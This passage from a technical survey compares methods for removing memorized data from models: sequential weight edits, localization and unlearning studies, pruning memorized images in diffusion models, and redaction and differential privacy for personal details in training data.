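Restoring the weights after each passage isolates the effect of each edit, but a company that receives 100 removal requests would want to make all the edits in one model. Hakimi and colleagues therefore applied 100 edits in succession to OLMo-7B. They ran each method three times, with the same 100 passages in different orders.

| | Passages recovered | WikiText perplexity (16.59 before editing) | HellaSwag | Factual questions |
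|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVE-MA, order 1 | 9% | 18.1 | −4.5 points | −1.5 points |
| OVE-MA, order 2 | 1% | 124.2 | −24.5 | −20.0 |
| OVE-MA, order 3 | 1% | 66.1 | −15.5 | −24.5 |
| REVS, order 1 | 26% | 19.1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| REVS, order 2 | 27% | 19.2 | −0.5 | −4.0 |
| REVS, order 3 | 25% | 17.8 | −0.5 | +2.5 |

OVE-MA, with up to five updates per passage, suppressed more text in all three orders but severely damaged the model in two of them. As with random head pruning in GPT-2-XL, some of the apparent forgetting may occur because the model can no longer write well. The order with the least damage also had the most recovered passages.

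Most of the increase in perplexity came between the 50th and 100th edits, so a trial with 50 requests could have looked safe. We also can't predict the total increase from the effect of a single edit. If 100 edits each raised the loss by the average amount from the earlier single-edit test, perplexity would reach about 18.8. Perplexity ended slightly below this for one order of edits and far above it for the others.

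The damage depends on the order of the edits partly because OVE-MA chooses neurons again from the updated model after each edit, so an early edit can change which neurons it edits later. OVE-MA also makes 44% of its updates in the final layer, where no later layer can compensate for an error. Whatever the exact cause, an engineer would need to check the model after every few edits and keep earlier copies of the weights.

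REVS made many more updates than OVE-MA but changed the weights less, so the number of updates is a misleading measure of how much each method changes the model. After 100 requests, the weights were 13.78 units from their original values with OVE-MA and 3.27 with REVS, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes over all edited vectors. Capping REVS at its first 20 updates per request does not provide a useful match either, because 99–100% of passages then remained recoverable.

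### Development data and other models

The comparison on OLMo-7B may favour OVE-MA because Hakimi and colleagues used 240 of the 634 test passages (38%) while developing the method. OVE-MA's lead over REVS is only 48 passages, so tuning on some of the same text could account for part of it. Results for the other 394 passages alone would be more convincing.

They then applied OVE to three other models without retuning it, and REVS suppressed more text than OVE did on all three. The Llama2 passages come from a public substitute for its undisclosed training data, so Llama2 may not have been trained on some of them.

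| | Recovered: OVE-MA, 5 updates | OVE-MA, 20 updates | REVS | Change in perplexity: OVE-MA, 5 updates | OVE-MA, 20 updates | REVS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 90.24% | 84.39% | 36.10% | +0.01% | +0.02% | +0.13% |
| SmolLM-360M | 72.67% | 65.33% | 14.00% | +4.6% | +10.7% | +1.1% |
| Llama2-7B | 57.67% | 18.00% | 14.00% | 0% | +0.07% | +140% |

On Llama2-7B, REVS left 12 fewer of the 300 passages recoverable than OVE-MA with up to 20 updates. This is not a real advantage, because REVS also more than doubled the model's perplexity and lowered its accuracy on factual questions by 8.8 points. OVE-MA hardly changed either measure, though it disrupted 16% of same-token predictions, compared with 12% for REVS.

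The results favor REVS much more strongly on SmolLM-360M, where it suppressed far more text than OVE-MA with up to five updates, raised perplexity less, and disrupted about the same share of same-token predictions. On OLMo-1B, REVS also suppressed far more text, but it disrupted 9.2% of same-token predictions, compared with 3.7% for OVE-MA at that setting.

The realized fraction probably explains part of OVE's weakness on the two smaller models. Their output vectors are shorter than OLMo-7B's but their vocabularies are about as large, so the average fraction is only 4.1% in OLMo-1B and 2.0% in SmolLM-360M. Both are below the 4.8% needed to reverse a neuron's contribution at strength 20. At these averages, reversal would require a strength above about 24 in OLMo-1B and 50 in SmolLM-360M. Retuning β might narrow the gap, but it would also enlarge the unwanted changes to other tokens. The realized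 fraction can't be the whole explanation, because Llama2-7B has a higher average fraction (12.8%) than OLMo-7B, yet OVE-MA with up to five updates suppressed less text in Llama2-7B.

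## Whether the edited parameters are where the data is stored

Hakimi and colleagues suppressed most of their OLMo-7B passages by editing selected neurons, but none by making the same kind of edit to random neurons. Such a result can show that editing the selected neurons works better than editing others, but not that training on the passages stored them in those neurons.

In the toy network, neuron B stores Marta's number by adding 2 to the score of "555" after her name. If an engineer leaves B alone and edits C, the weekday neuron, so that it also subtracts 2 from "555", the probability of "555" after Marta's name falls from 67% to 21%, because C is active there too. Zeroing B would lower it by the same amount. The edit to C also improves the helpline sentence, raising "0800" from 58% to 71%, so judged by output, it is at least as good as zeroing B. But B still adds 2 to "555", and if later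 training undoes the change to C, the probability of "555" will rise again.

A company that only serves outputs from a fixed model may not care which neuron its engineers edited. The choice matters much more to someone who publishes the weights, since anyone can then train the model further.

### Why one method can't validate another

*LACUNA* argues that checking one localization method against another is circular, because two methods can pick the same components without either being correct. For example, Zero-Out and a mask trained to preserve a sequence can both underrate redundant neurons, so they could agree that a neuron doesn't matter even though it can produce the entire number on its own.

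A successful edit is also weak evidence that the data is stored in the edited parameters, unless researchers try editing other parameters for comparison. In a stronger test, researchers plant data in known parameters and check whether a method can find them, as in the INJ benchmark.

### Editing facts in other layers

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared the place where a fact seems to be with the place where an edit works. They studied short facts, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, and located them by causal tracing:

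1. Run the model on the prompt and record the output of every MLP layer.
2. Add random noise to the subject's tokens, so that the model no longer gives the right answer. In the Space Needle example, the probability of "Seattle" fell from 92% to 0.1%.
3. Copy the recorded outputs of a few neighbouring layers back into the noisy run, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

Layers that restore a lot of the probability presumably store the fact. Hase and colleagues then used ROME, a method that rewrites one MLP layer so that the model gives a false answer. They edited 652 facts in GPT-J, trying nine layers for each.

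Tracing results were almost no help in choosing where to edit. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, tracing results and edit success had a correlation of −0.13. Across all nine layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

This is partly a ceiling effect, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tested three other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing the right answer instead of replacing it. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points, even though there was far more variance left to explain.

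Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers contribute. Tracing may therefore correctly show which layers carry a fact but still be a poor guide to which layers to edit. Their evidence comes from one-word answers in two models with at most 6 billion parameters. Memorized passages could behave differently, since an edit has to stop the model from producing a sequence of tokens rather than make it give one new answer.

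### Unlearning in the wrong place

Causal tracing might be a bad localization method. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) removed this uncertainty in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by planting the knowledge themselves.

They first tested existing methods on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, of which the model had to forget 10%. For each method, they trained only the 10% of MLP output vectors it ranked highest, and compared the results with training a random 10%. Because unlearning can always increase forgetting by sacrificing retention, they blended the original and unlearned weights in different proportions and measured both at each proportion. The area under the resulting curve, which is based on extraction strength, is larger when the model forgets more for the same loss of retained answers.

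| Vectors trained | Llama-3.1-8B: area under the curve | Forget quality at 95% utility | OLMo-2-7B: area under the curve | Forget quality at 95% utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activation size | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Higher is better in every column, so random selection did better in all four comparisons. MemFlex and WAGLE both score components by their gradients on the forget and retain sets. Lee and colleagues adapted both methods to rank whole vectors, which might have put the methods at a disadvantage. But WAGLE also failed to beat random selection when they ran it on single weights, which is how its designers meant it to be used. In two further tests, WAGLE had a slightly larger area under the curve than random selection but worse forget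 quality.

The controlled experiment then assumed perfect localization:

1. Train a model on the retain set only, using all its weights.
2. Pick a random 10% of the output vectors and train only those on the forget set, so that everything the model learns from it goes into them.
3. Pick another random 10% that doesn't overlap with the planted vectors.
4. Run the same unlearning method on the planted vectors in one copy of the model and on the other vectors in a second copy.

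Lee and colleagues repeated this with four unlearning methods, two models and five random seeds. Training the planted vectors gave a larger area under the curve in four of the eight comparisons and better forget quality in five. All the p-values were above 0.3. This doesn't prove that location makes no difference, but the average areas differed by at most 0.007, whereas on the Llama model they ranged from about 0.50 to 0.62 depending on the unlearning method.

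The result is probably due to the fact that different combinations of neuron contributions can add up to the same total. When Lee and colleagues trained the model to match the MLP outputs of the copy that had never seen the forget set, the unrelated vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as the planted ones. In the toy network, neuron C likewise cancels neuron B's contribution to the sum.

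This is strong evidence that a successful fine-tuning edit doesn't prove where an item is stored, because the location was known in these models and training elsewhere worked just as well. Location may still matter for other kinds of edit. If Lee and colleagues had zeroed the vectors instead of training them, removing the planted 10% would probably have disrupted the planted answers far more than removing the unrelated 10%. They also measured the models immediately after unlearning, when a cancelled memory and an erased one can look alike.

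### Edits that last longer

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) argues that where an edit is made matters mainly for how well it holds up. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the researchers changed facts about which sport an athlete plays. Earlier work had divided this kind of recall into two stages: middle layers look up the athlete's sport, and later components extract it and turn it into an answer. An edit to the second stage could leave the looked-up sport inside the model, which might still retrieve it another way.

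To find the lookup layers, Guo and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the sport from the model's internal vectors. They chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rises sharply. They then fine-tuned only those layers and compared the results with those from fine-tuning components chosen by causal tracing, randomly chosen components, or the whole model. The localized and random versions had equal numbers of trainable parameters.

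The lookup edits carried over much better to a different form of question. When Guo and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions about the 16 or 64 edited athletes, models with lookup edits gave the edited answer over 40 percentage points more often than models with the alternative edits. They also trained each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after causal-tracing edits, but only about 20% after lookup edits.

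A model guessing among three sports is right about a third of the time, so the 63% is less striking than it sounds. The test was also informative for only one of the tasks. When the edit covered every athlete in a sport, learning half of them revealed the answer for the rest, and for a more varied set of facts, none of the edited models relearned much.

Guo and colleagues also found that probes could still recover the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly after causal-tracing edits, but much less well after lookup edits. This evidence deserves less weight because they had used probes to choose the lookup layers, so the check favours their own method. The multiple-choice and retraining results don't have that problem.

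Their results are compatible with those of Hase and Lee and their colleagues. Edits in many places can produce the right answer immediately afterward, but some may be easier to undo. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, also call for tests of the parameters themselves, because testing behaviour alone has limits.

### Planting personal details in known weights

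*LACUNA* combines planted data with a test of further training. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues built it from OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters:

1. They took 1,200 synthetic people, each with details such as an email address and a driver's licence number, and divided them into six groups.
2. They gave each group its own random 5% of the weights, with no overlap. The input embeddings, normalization layers and last two layers were off limits.
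3. They continued training on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people. Ordinary text could change any weight, while text about a person changed only the weights of that person's group.
4. They trained the last two layers to answer questions, using 150 of the people.
5. They kept people whose details the model had memorized, and made three groups the forget set and the other three the retain set.

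The details to forget therefore went into a known 15% of the eligible weights. To measure whether an unlearning method changes those weights in particular, *LACUNA* uses the AUC, the probability that a random weight from this 15% gets a higher change score than a random weight from outside it. A method that changes weights indiscriminately gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The change score can measure how far a weight moved or whether it moved back towards its value before the details were planted, and *LACUNA* uses the version that suits each method best.

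The testbed compares three existing methods with OracleGrad, which is given the true location. SimNPO can change any weight. AlphaEdit rewrites MLP layers chosen in advance, and MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts of the network to change. OracleGrad changes only the planted weights, raising the loss on the forget set and lowering it on the retain set. The table gives the results for email addresses.

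| | Forget set: tokens still correct | Retain set: tokens correct | Change in MMLU (points) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B: AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| 1B: MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 1B: SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| 1B: OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 | 0.915 |
| 7B: AlphaEdit | 37.1% | 69.2% | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| 7B: MemFlex | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
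| 7B: SimNPO | 9.8% | 100% | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| 7B: OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 | 0.911 |

SimNPO and MemFlex suppressed most of the email addresses, but were barely more likely to edit the weights that stored them than other weights. This agrees with Lee and colleagues that a method can suppress an item without locating the weights that store it.

However, the low scores are partly due to the design. The planted weights are single entries scattered at random through the network, and a method that selects whole layers or modules can't match that pattern. Scoring AlphaEdit and MemFlex only within the modules they can edit didn't raise their scores. OracleGrad scores high because it is restricted to the planted weights, so its score doesn't measure how easy they would be to find.

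High retain scores are also easier to achieve than they look. The forget and retain sets always contain different kinds of PII, because some methods did poorly when both contained the same kind. A method could therefore suppress every email address the model has memorized and still score 100% on the retain set.

### Whether the details return after further training

To test how durable the unlearning is, *LACUNA* trains each unlearned model on personal details of people outside the forget and retain sets. It then asks the model repeatedly about 100 people in the forget set and counts those whose details the model outputs at least once. The extra training never includes the forgotten details, so any that return must have survived in some form or be guessable.

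OracleGrad leaked the least for email addresses, SimNPO leaked some, and AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large part of the forget set. The researchers take this as a sign that precise edits erase information, while imprecise ones only hide it.

Incomplete removal could also explain part of the pattern. Before any further training, the 1B models edited with AlphaEdit and MemFlex still predicted 63% and 37% of the email tokens correctly, so some of what leaked afterwards had never been removed. The 7B model gives a fairer comparison because MemFlex and OracleGrad had both reduced this figure to 1.6%. MemFlex still leaked more email addresses than OracleGrad there, which supports a difference in how thoroughly the two methods removed them.

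The exceptions weaken the link to precision. SimNPO resisted further training as well as OracleGrad did for phone numbers and driver's licences, despite an AUC of about 0.52. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers from the 7B model. SimNPO and OracleGrad also tended to leak the same people's details, so some details may be hard to remove by any method, but this overlap is based on very few leaks.

*LACUNA* also lacks the random-set comparison that Lee and colleagues made. It reports no run that applies OracleGrad's objective to an equally large random set of weights outside the planted one. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether OracleGrad did well because it was given the location, because it changed only 15% of the eligible weights, or because its objective suited the task. Lee and colleagues found that an unrelated set can do as well immediately after unlearning, but we don't yet know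 whether it would also do as well after further training.

### Planted and natural storage

As with the INJ benchmark, results on planted data may not carry over to natural memories, because ordinary training can change every weight.

*LACUNA* suggests that confining an item to chosen weights makes it harder to memorize. Models memorized more when training could use all the weights, and they memorized too little to be useful when each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights. The 5% used in the 7B model is still roughly 300 million weights for 200 people. Eichin and colleagues stopped Pythia-1B from reciting their 64 sequences by zeroing only about 16,000 weights, but disrupting recitation is easier than getting a model to memorize the text.

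The model also needs more than the planted weights to produce the number. After "Ring Marta Voss on", attention heads built by ordinary training still have to bring Marta's name to the right position. Researchers who plant a number therefore know where training wrote it, but not everything the model uses to retrieve it.

Lee and colleagues tried to make their planted models more natural by using 10% of the weights, a proportion at which the model learned about as well as it did with all of them, but they acknowledge that this may not be enough. *LACUNA* accepts that ordinary models may not store memories very locally. It suggests confining sensitive data to particular weights from the start, which means changing how the model is trained instead of repairing it afterwards.

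Planted data is therefore more useful for ruling out localization methods than for validating them. If a method can't find data planted in a known place, there is little reason to trust it to find data in an unknown one. But a method that finds planted data might still fail on data the model memorized in ordinary training.

### The same dispute in image generators

Text-to-image models provide a test on naturally memorized data. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, the text embedding, which guides every step through cross-attention layers. Different starting noise normally produces different pictures, but with a memorized caption the model produces nearly the same training image every time.

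Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, used this regularity to search for responsible neurons in Stable Diffusion v1.4. Their method, NeMo, works on one caption at a time:

1. It compares the model's first denoising step across ten different starts. Very similar steps indicate memorization.
2. It looks in the cross-attention layers for neurons whose activation is unusual for this caption, at first more than five standard deviations from normal, and switches them off. It keeps lowering the threshold, and adds the most active neurons in each layer, until the first steps are no more alike than for ordinary captions.
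3. It switches the neurons back on, first by layer and then singly, and drops any that aren't needed to keep the similarity low.

Often only a few neurons remained, sometimes just one. Hintersdorf and colleagues conclude that a handful of neurons can be responsible for memorizing an image, and that switching them off prevents copying. They used random neurons as a control. This comparison can show that the selected neurons affect copying more than random ones do, but not that they contain the image.

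Their own account is more cautious. They describe the neurons as triggers and say that other parts of the network, such as its convolutional layers, carry out the replication. A single neuron could plausibly trigger the replication of an image with several hundred thousand pixels, but it is hard to see how it could store the image.

Chavhan and colleagues reported in the same year that memorization lies in a small subspace of the model, a set of weights that can be pruned for many memorized captions at once. They scored each weight with Wanda, a pruning method for language models that multiplies the size of the weight by the size of the activations that reach it. They then pruned the MLP weights that scored highest on memorized captions compared with an empty prompt.

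Both methods start from captions. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the pruned models could still produce the images from other inputs. All five NeMo researchers took part in the study, which partly reassesses their own earlier claim.

Their test, DoRI, searches over text embeddings instead of captions. It starts from an embedding and adjusts it for 50 steps to try to make the model generate the target image. An image counts as replicated if at least one of ten generated pictures matches it closely enough.

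| | Replicated from the caption | Replicated after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, unpruned | 98% | – |
| v1.4 after NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| v1.4 after Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| v2.0 after NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| v2.0 after Wanda | 0% | 53% |
| v1.4, images it had not memorized | 0% | 0% |

The last row is an important control because the search uses the target image. With enough steps, the search could put the picture into the embedding and make the model draw something it had never memorized. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that drawing an unmemorized image this way takes over 500 steps, while one step brought back 73% of the images after NeMo. So pruning left some information about the images in the model. The control would be stronger if it used the same images and a model trained without them, because some pictures may be easier to draw than others.

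Pruning more didn't solve the problem. Repeating NeMo on the newly found embeddings still left the model vulnerable. Removing 10% of the weights with Wanda instead of 1% eliminated the memorized images, but made the model's other images much worse.

### Is locality an illusion?

Kowalczuk and colleagues go further and argue that memorization in these models isn't local at all. They give three kinds of evidence, each more interesting in light of the pruning failures.

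Starting from 100 random embeddings, the search found 100 different embeddings that produce one memorized image, and these were further apart than the random ones. A filter therefore couldn't block them all by covering a single region of input space. But this is weak evidence about where the image is stored in the weights, since many different inputs can lead to the same stored data. The researchers suggest that an embedding needn't be exact as long as it steers the model towards the memorized internal state, and such a state could be quite compact.

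The activations also differ. Kowalczuk and colleagues compared the network's activity for these 100 embeddings with its activity for the captions of 100 different memorized images. In most layers, activity varied about as much across the embeddings as across the captions, even though the embeddings all produce the same picture. But the comparison covers only the first denoising step, when the picture is still almost entirely noise and the different inputs have had little time to converge.

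The pruning methods select different weights for different triggers of the same image. Kowalczuk and colleagues measured the overlap as the number of weights selected for both triggers divided by the number selected for either. For Wanda, the overlap stayed below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 in the others, but NeMo selects no neurons in three of the seven layers, which counts as complete overlap. For both methods, the overlap between triggers of one image was about as high as the overlap between captions of different images.

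This is good evidence that NeMo and Wanda don't find weights specific to an image, but it doesn't rule out that such weights exist. Both methods choose components using activations, so if the activations vary from one trigger to another, the selection will too, wherever the image is stored.

### Fine-tuning without choosing a location

Kowalczuk and colleagues propose changing all the weights instead. They first use a pruned model to make substitute pictures, which resemble the memorized image in content and style but don't copy it. They then repeatedly search for embeddings that still make the model produce the original, and train it to produce the substitutes instead. They include ordinary captioned images in the same training, which preserves the model's general ability.

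After five passes, the search could replicate 2% of the images in v1.4 and 6% in v2.0. A standard measure of image quality, on which lower is better, improved slightly in v1.4, from 14.44 to 13.61. SISS, a method for unlearning individual images, left 39% replicable under the same search, and two methods designed to remove whole concepts left 97–98%.

As a remedy, this method looks much better than pruning. Some of its advantage may come from training against the same kind of search that the researchers later used to test it, so a different search might recover more memorized output. Its success is also weaker evidence against locality than it seems, because changing every weight is not the only way it differs from NeMo and Wanda. It also trains weights instead of zeroing them and uses many triggers instead of one caption. Kowalczuk and colleagues take the failure of fine-tuning with small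 add-on matrices as a sign that the change must be global, but such matrices limit the form of the change and can still act across the whole network. A more direct test of locality would run the same training on only the weights that NeMo or Wanda selects, and separately on an equal number of random weights.

### Telling distributed storage from poor localization

If training spreads a memorized item over much of the network, a localization method will select inconsistent components, and the item will remain after they are removed. The same will happen if the item is stored in a small set of weights that the method fails to find. More failures of existing methods therefore can't show which explanation is correct.

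Researchers could usefully calibrate the methods on planted items with different degrees of spread, from a few neurons in one layer to single weights across the network. If a method reliably found all of these but found nothing for a natural memory, that would be evidence of distributed storage. No current method is close to that reliable. Even the learned masks missed most of the planted neurons in one of Chang and colleagues' settings, and in *LACUNA* no existing method did much better than chance.

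Researchers could also avoid planting altogether by training twins. They would take one checkpoint and continue training two copies on the same text in the same order, except that only one copy sees the passage. The weights would then differ only because of the passage and its knock-on effects, which a short run would keep small. Two exchanges between the twins would be informative:

- Copy weights from the twin that never saw the passage into the one that did, a few at a time, until no prompt or search brings the passage back.
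- Copy weights in the other direction until the clean twin can recite the passage.

Copying weights from the model that memorized the passage into its clean twin, which never saw it, distinguishes weights that store the passage from weights that only trigger its recitation. Replacing one crucial weight in the first model might stop recitation, but copying that weight into the twin shouldn't produce the passage. Suppose a small set of weights, chosen by how much they differ between the two models, is enough to stop recitation in one and produce it in the other. If the localization method's own ranking needs far more weights to do the same, the passage is stored locally and the method is poor at finding it. If every ranking tried needs a large share of the network, distributed storage becomes the better explanation, although a more effective ranking could still overturn it.

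Giving the clean twin the same further training would also improve the tests of recovery, by showing how many details return only because the model can guess them. The edits being compared should suppress memorized output equally before that training, so that a method doesn't appear fragile only because it removed less.

For planted data, *LACUNA* has already released its models and the masks that mark the planted weights, so adding a comparison with a random 15% of weights would take about as much computation as running OracleGrad again.

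## Redacting the training data

Redaction doesn't require knowing where a model stores a memorized item. If a phone number never reaches the training data, the model's weights can't store it, and neither better prompts nor further training will make the model produce it, except by chance. However, it is hard to find every copy of the number without also masking a lot of harmless text.

### From detection to training

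Developers first have to detect the sensitive spans. Simple pattern-matching rules work well for anything with a fixed format, such as an email address, which is a run of characters, an @ sign and a domain name. Names and places have no such format, so developers find them with a named entity recognizer, a model trained on labelled text to mark which words refer to people, places or organizations. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, covered 21 kinds of entity with taggers from two open-source tools, Flair and Microsoft's Presidio. They point out that no public recognizer tags personally identifiable information that takes real understanding of language to spot, such as a description of somebody's appearance.

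Developers then change each detected span. The table shows what the options do to the line about Marta.

| Method | The line in the training data | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the spans | "Ring on after six" | Breaks the grammar |
| Use one mask for everything | "Ring MASK on MASK after six" | Hides what kind of word was there |
| Use a tag for each type | "Ring NAME on PHONE after six" | The model may write the tags in its answers |
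| Use the same false values in every copy | "Ring Ines Holt on 555 0199 after six" | An attacker can link everything written about one person |
| Use new false values in each copy | "Ring Ines Holt on 555 0199…" in one copy, "Ring Paul Reese on 555 0163…" in the next | Documents about one person no longer fit together |

Lukas and colleagues chose a single mask because it reveals the least. If each person instead has a consistent false name, a reader who learns that "Ines Holt" chairs the parish council and broke her leg in March may work out who she is.

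Finally, developers train the model on the redacted text. The model may well memorize the rest of the line, so redaction suits PII much better than copyrighted prose, where the whole passage is sensitive.

After redaction, a tester should try both the original prompt and the masked one, because the model may have seen "Ring MASK on" many times and "Ring Marta Voss on" never. If the detector caught the name in one copy but missed the phone number, the masked prompt might reveal the number when the original prompt doesn't.

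### Missed details and needless masks

A detector can miss a sensitive span or mask a harmless one. Recall is the share of sensitive spans that it masks, and precision is the share of its masks that cover something sensitive. Suppose a set of documents contains 100 phone numbers, and a detector masks 120 spans, of which 95 are phone numbers. Its recall is 95% and its precision is 79%. It leaves five phone numbers in the data and masks 25 harmless spans, such as prices or order codes.

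Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, measured both for Presidio on medical conversations to which they had added invented personal details:

| | Precision | Recall | Recall if the type must also be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phone numbers | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
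| Names of people | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Web addresses | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Locations | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Dates and times | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Presidio found every date, but 87 of every 100 spans it masked as dates were something else, such as medication quantities and ZIP codes. A medical model trained on this text would miss many of the doses it should learn. Presidio also left 38% of locations unmasked. Furukawa and Oprea write that nearly half stayed unmasked, but that figure matches the last column, which also counts locations masked under the wrong type as missed.

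The results for legal conversations match those for medical ones to two decimal places in almost every cell. Similar recall is unsurprising, since the researchers generated the personal details for both sets in much the same way. The similar precision is surprising, because false alarms come mostly from the surrounding text, and medical and legal questions have little text in common.

### Missed copies

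These figures count mentions, but Marta is safe only if every copy of her number is gone. If a detector has recall *r* and misses each of *n* copies independently, the probability that at least one copy survives is

1 − *r*ⁿ

With 95% recall and 20 copies, that is 64%. To bring it down to 5%, the detector would need a recall of 99.7%.

Misses may be close to independent when the copies appear in different sentences, because a recognizer relies on the surrounding words. If all 20 copies are identical, context included, a typical detector makes the same decision every time. It then masks all of them 95% of the time and none of them 5% of the time. On average, one copy survives in either case, but the distributions are very different:

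| Copies that survive | Independent misses | Identical misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 95% |
| 1 | 38% | 0% |
| 2–5 | 26% | 0% |
| 6–19 | 0.03% | 0% |
| 20 | practically 0% | 5% |

Redaction removes more numbers completely when its misses are identical than when they are independent, but identical misses can still lead to more memorization. If a model must see at least six copies of a number to memorize it, independent misses leave enough copies in about 1 case in 3,000, compared with 1 in 20 for identical misses. If one copy is enough, the number is memorized in 64% of cases with independent misses and 5% with identical ones. If the risk is proportional to the number of copies left, the average leak rate is the same for both.

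The evidence is mixed on which of these is most realistic. In fine-tuned GPT-2 models, Lukas and colleagues found that PII that appeared twice as often leaked about twice as often. They contrast this with Kandpal and colleagues' earlier finding that memorization rose faster than the number of copies in models trained from scratch. Furukawa and Oprea found no consistent relationship, but all the details they studied appeared fewer than ten times. Prashanth and colleagues found that models can memorize some text after very few exposures, so developers shouldn't count on any number of copies being safe.

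Identical misses also affect the same people each time. If a recognizer doesn't know an unusual surname, people with that surname may get no protection, no matter how many documents the developers scrub.

A search through the whole corpus can fix most independent misses. Once the detector has found Marta's number in one place, developers can mask every exact copy of it, including those the detector missed. The number then remains in the data only if the detector missed all 20 copies, which practically never happens when misses are independent. The search can't fix identical misses, which require a different detector. It also works better for phone numbers than for names, because searching for "Rose" would also mask mentions of the flower.

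### How redaction differs from deduplication

Deduplication removes repeated passages or documents and keeps one copy, whatever it contains. If the training data has 20 identical copies of Marta's line, deduplication keeps one, including the phone number. Redaction keeps all 20 copies but removes the phone number wherever the detector finds it.

Deduplication and redaction work well together. After deduplication, a detector with 95% recall has a 5% chance of missing Marta's number, and if it does, the number stays in the data once instead of 20 times. But deduplication doesn't help much if the number appears in 20 different emails, because no two of them are duplicates.

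### How often and when a model sees a detail

The Hubble models offer controlled evidence on the effect of copies that survive redaction. Wei and colleagues trained two versions of each main model. The perturbed version was trained on data that included inserted biographies, book passages and test questions, while the standard version was trained in the same way without them. To keep the number of copies accurate, the researchers also removed 7,540 documents that matched an insertion. The standard models therefore show how a model behaves after near-perfect removal, including how many details it can still guess.

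These eight models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens of text. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that only the frequency of copies relative to the size of the corpus matters. If so, 20 surviving copies in 500 billion tokens carry about the same risk as four in 100 billion. They therefore recommend diluting sensitive data with more text. Dilution is little help when fine-tuning on a company's own records, because the data set is small and full of personal details.

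Wei and colleagues also tested the effect of timing by training six more models, each with 1 billion parameters, and inserting the text at different stages. They found that a model can forget sensitive data if the data stops appearing in training, and they recommend placing such data early. A copy that the detector misses is therefore probably more dangerous near the end of training than at the start, so developers with limited time for manual checks should spend it on the text used last. Early placement is a weaker safeguard than redaction, however, because the model may still reproduce a detail that it seems to have forgotten.

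Hubble could also serve as a rough model of imperfect redaction. A detector with 94% recall would leave about 16 of 256 copies unredacted, and Hubble contains texts randomly assigned to each of those frequencies. The comparison isn't exact because Hubble varies how many times a whole text appears. Real redaction masks only the number in the other 240 copies, so the model still learns the words around it.

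### Leakage after scrubbing and differential privacy

Lukas and colleagues ran an early test of whether redaction, which they call scrubbing, stops leaks. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters on European Court of Human Rights cases, Enron emails and Yelp reviews of healthcare providers. They trained some models on the original text, some on scrubbed text and some with differential privacy.

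Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the model. During training, it caps the size of each record's gradient and adds random noise. Formally, for any two data sets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *O* of possible models,

P(training on *D* gives a model in *O*) ≤ e^ε · P(training on *D′* gives a model in *O*) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. Lukas and colleagues set ε to 8, similar to values that Apple and Google have used. This guarantee is loose, because e⁸ is almost 3,000, but protection in practice can be much stronger than the guarantee. In *LLM-PBE*, a toolkit for privacy tests, Li, Hong and colleagues (2024) note that training a large model from scratch with differential privacy takes enormous computing power, though fine-tuning with it is feasible.

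Lukas and colleagues attacked the models in three ways:

- **Extraction:** generate about 4 million tokens without a prompt and collect the PII, leaving out anything that the original GPT-2 also produces.
- **Reconstruction:** take a training sentence with its PII masked and try to fill in a missing name.
- **Inference:** do the same with a list of 100 candidates that includes the right answer.

They also tested whether an attacker could tell training sentences from new ones. An AUC of 0.5 means the attacker did no better than chance. The table shows their results for GPT-2 Large on the court cases.

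| | Ordinary training | Differential privacy | Scrubbing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PII extracted | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Names reconstructed | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Right candidate chosen from 100 | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Telling training sentences from new ones (AUC) | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Perplexity | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

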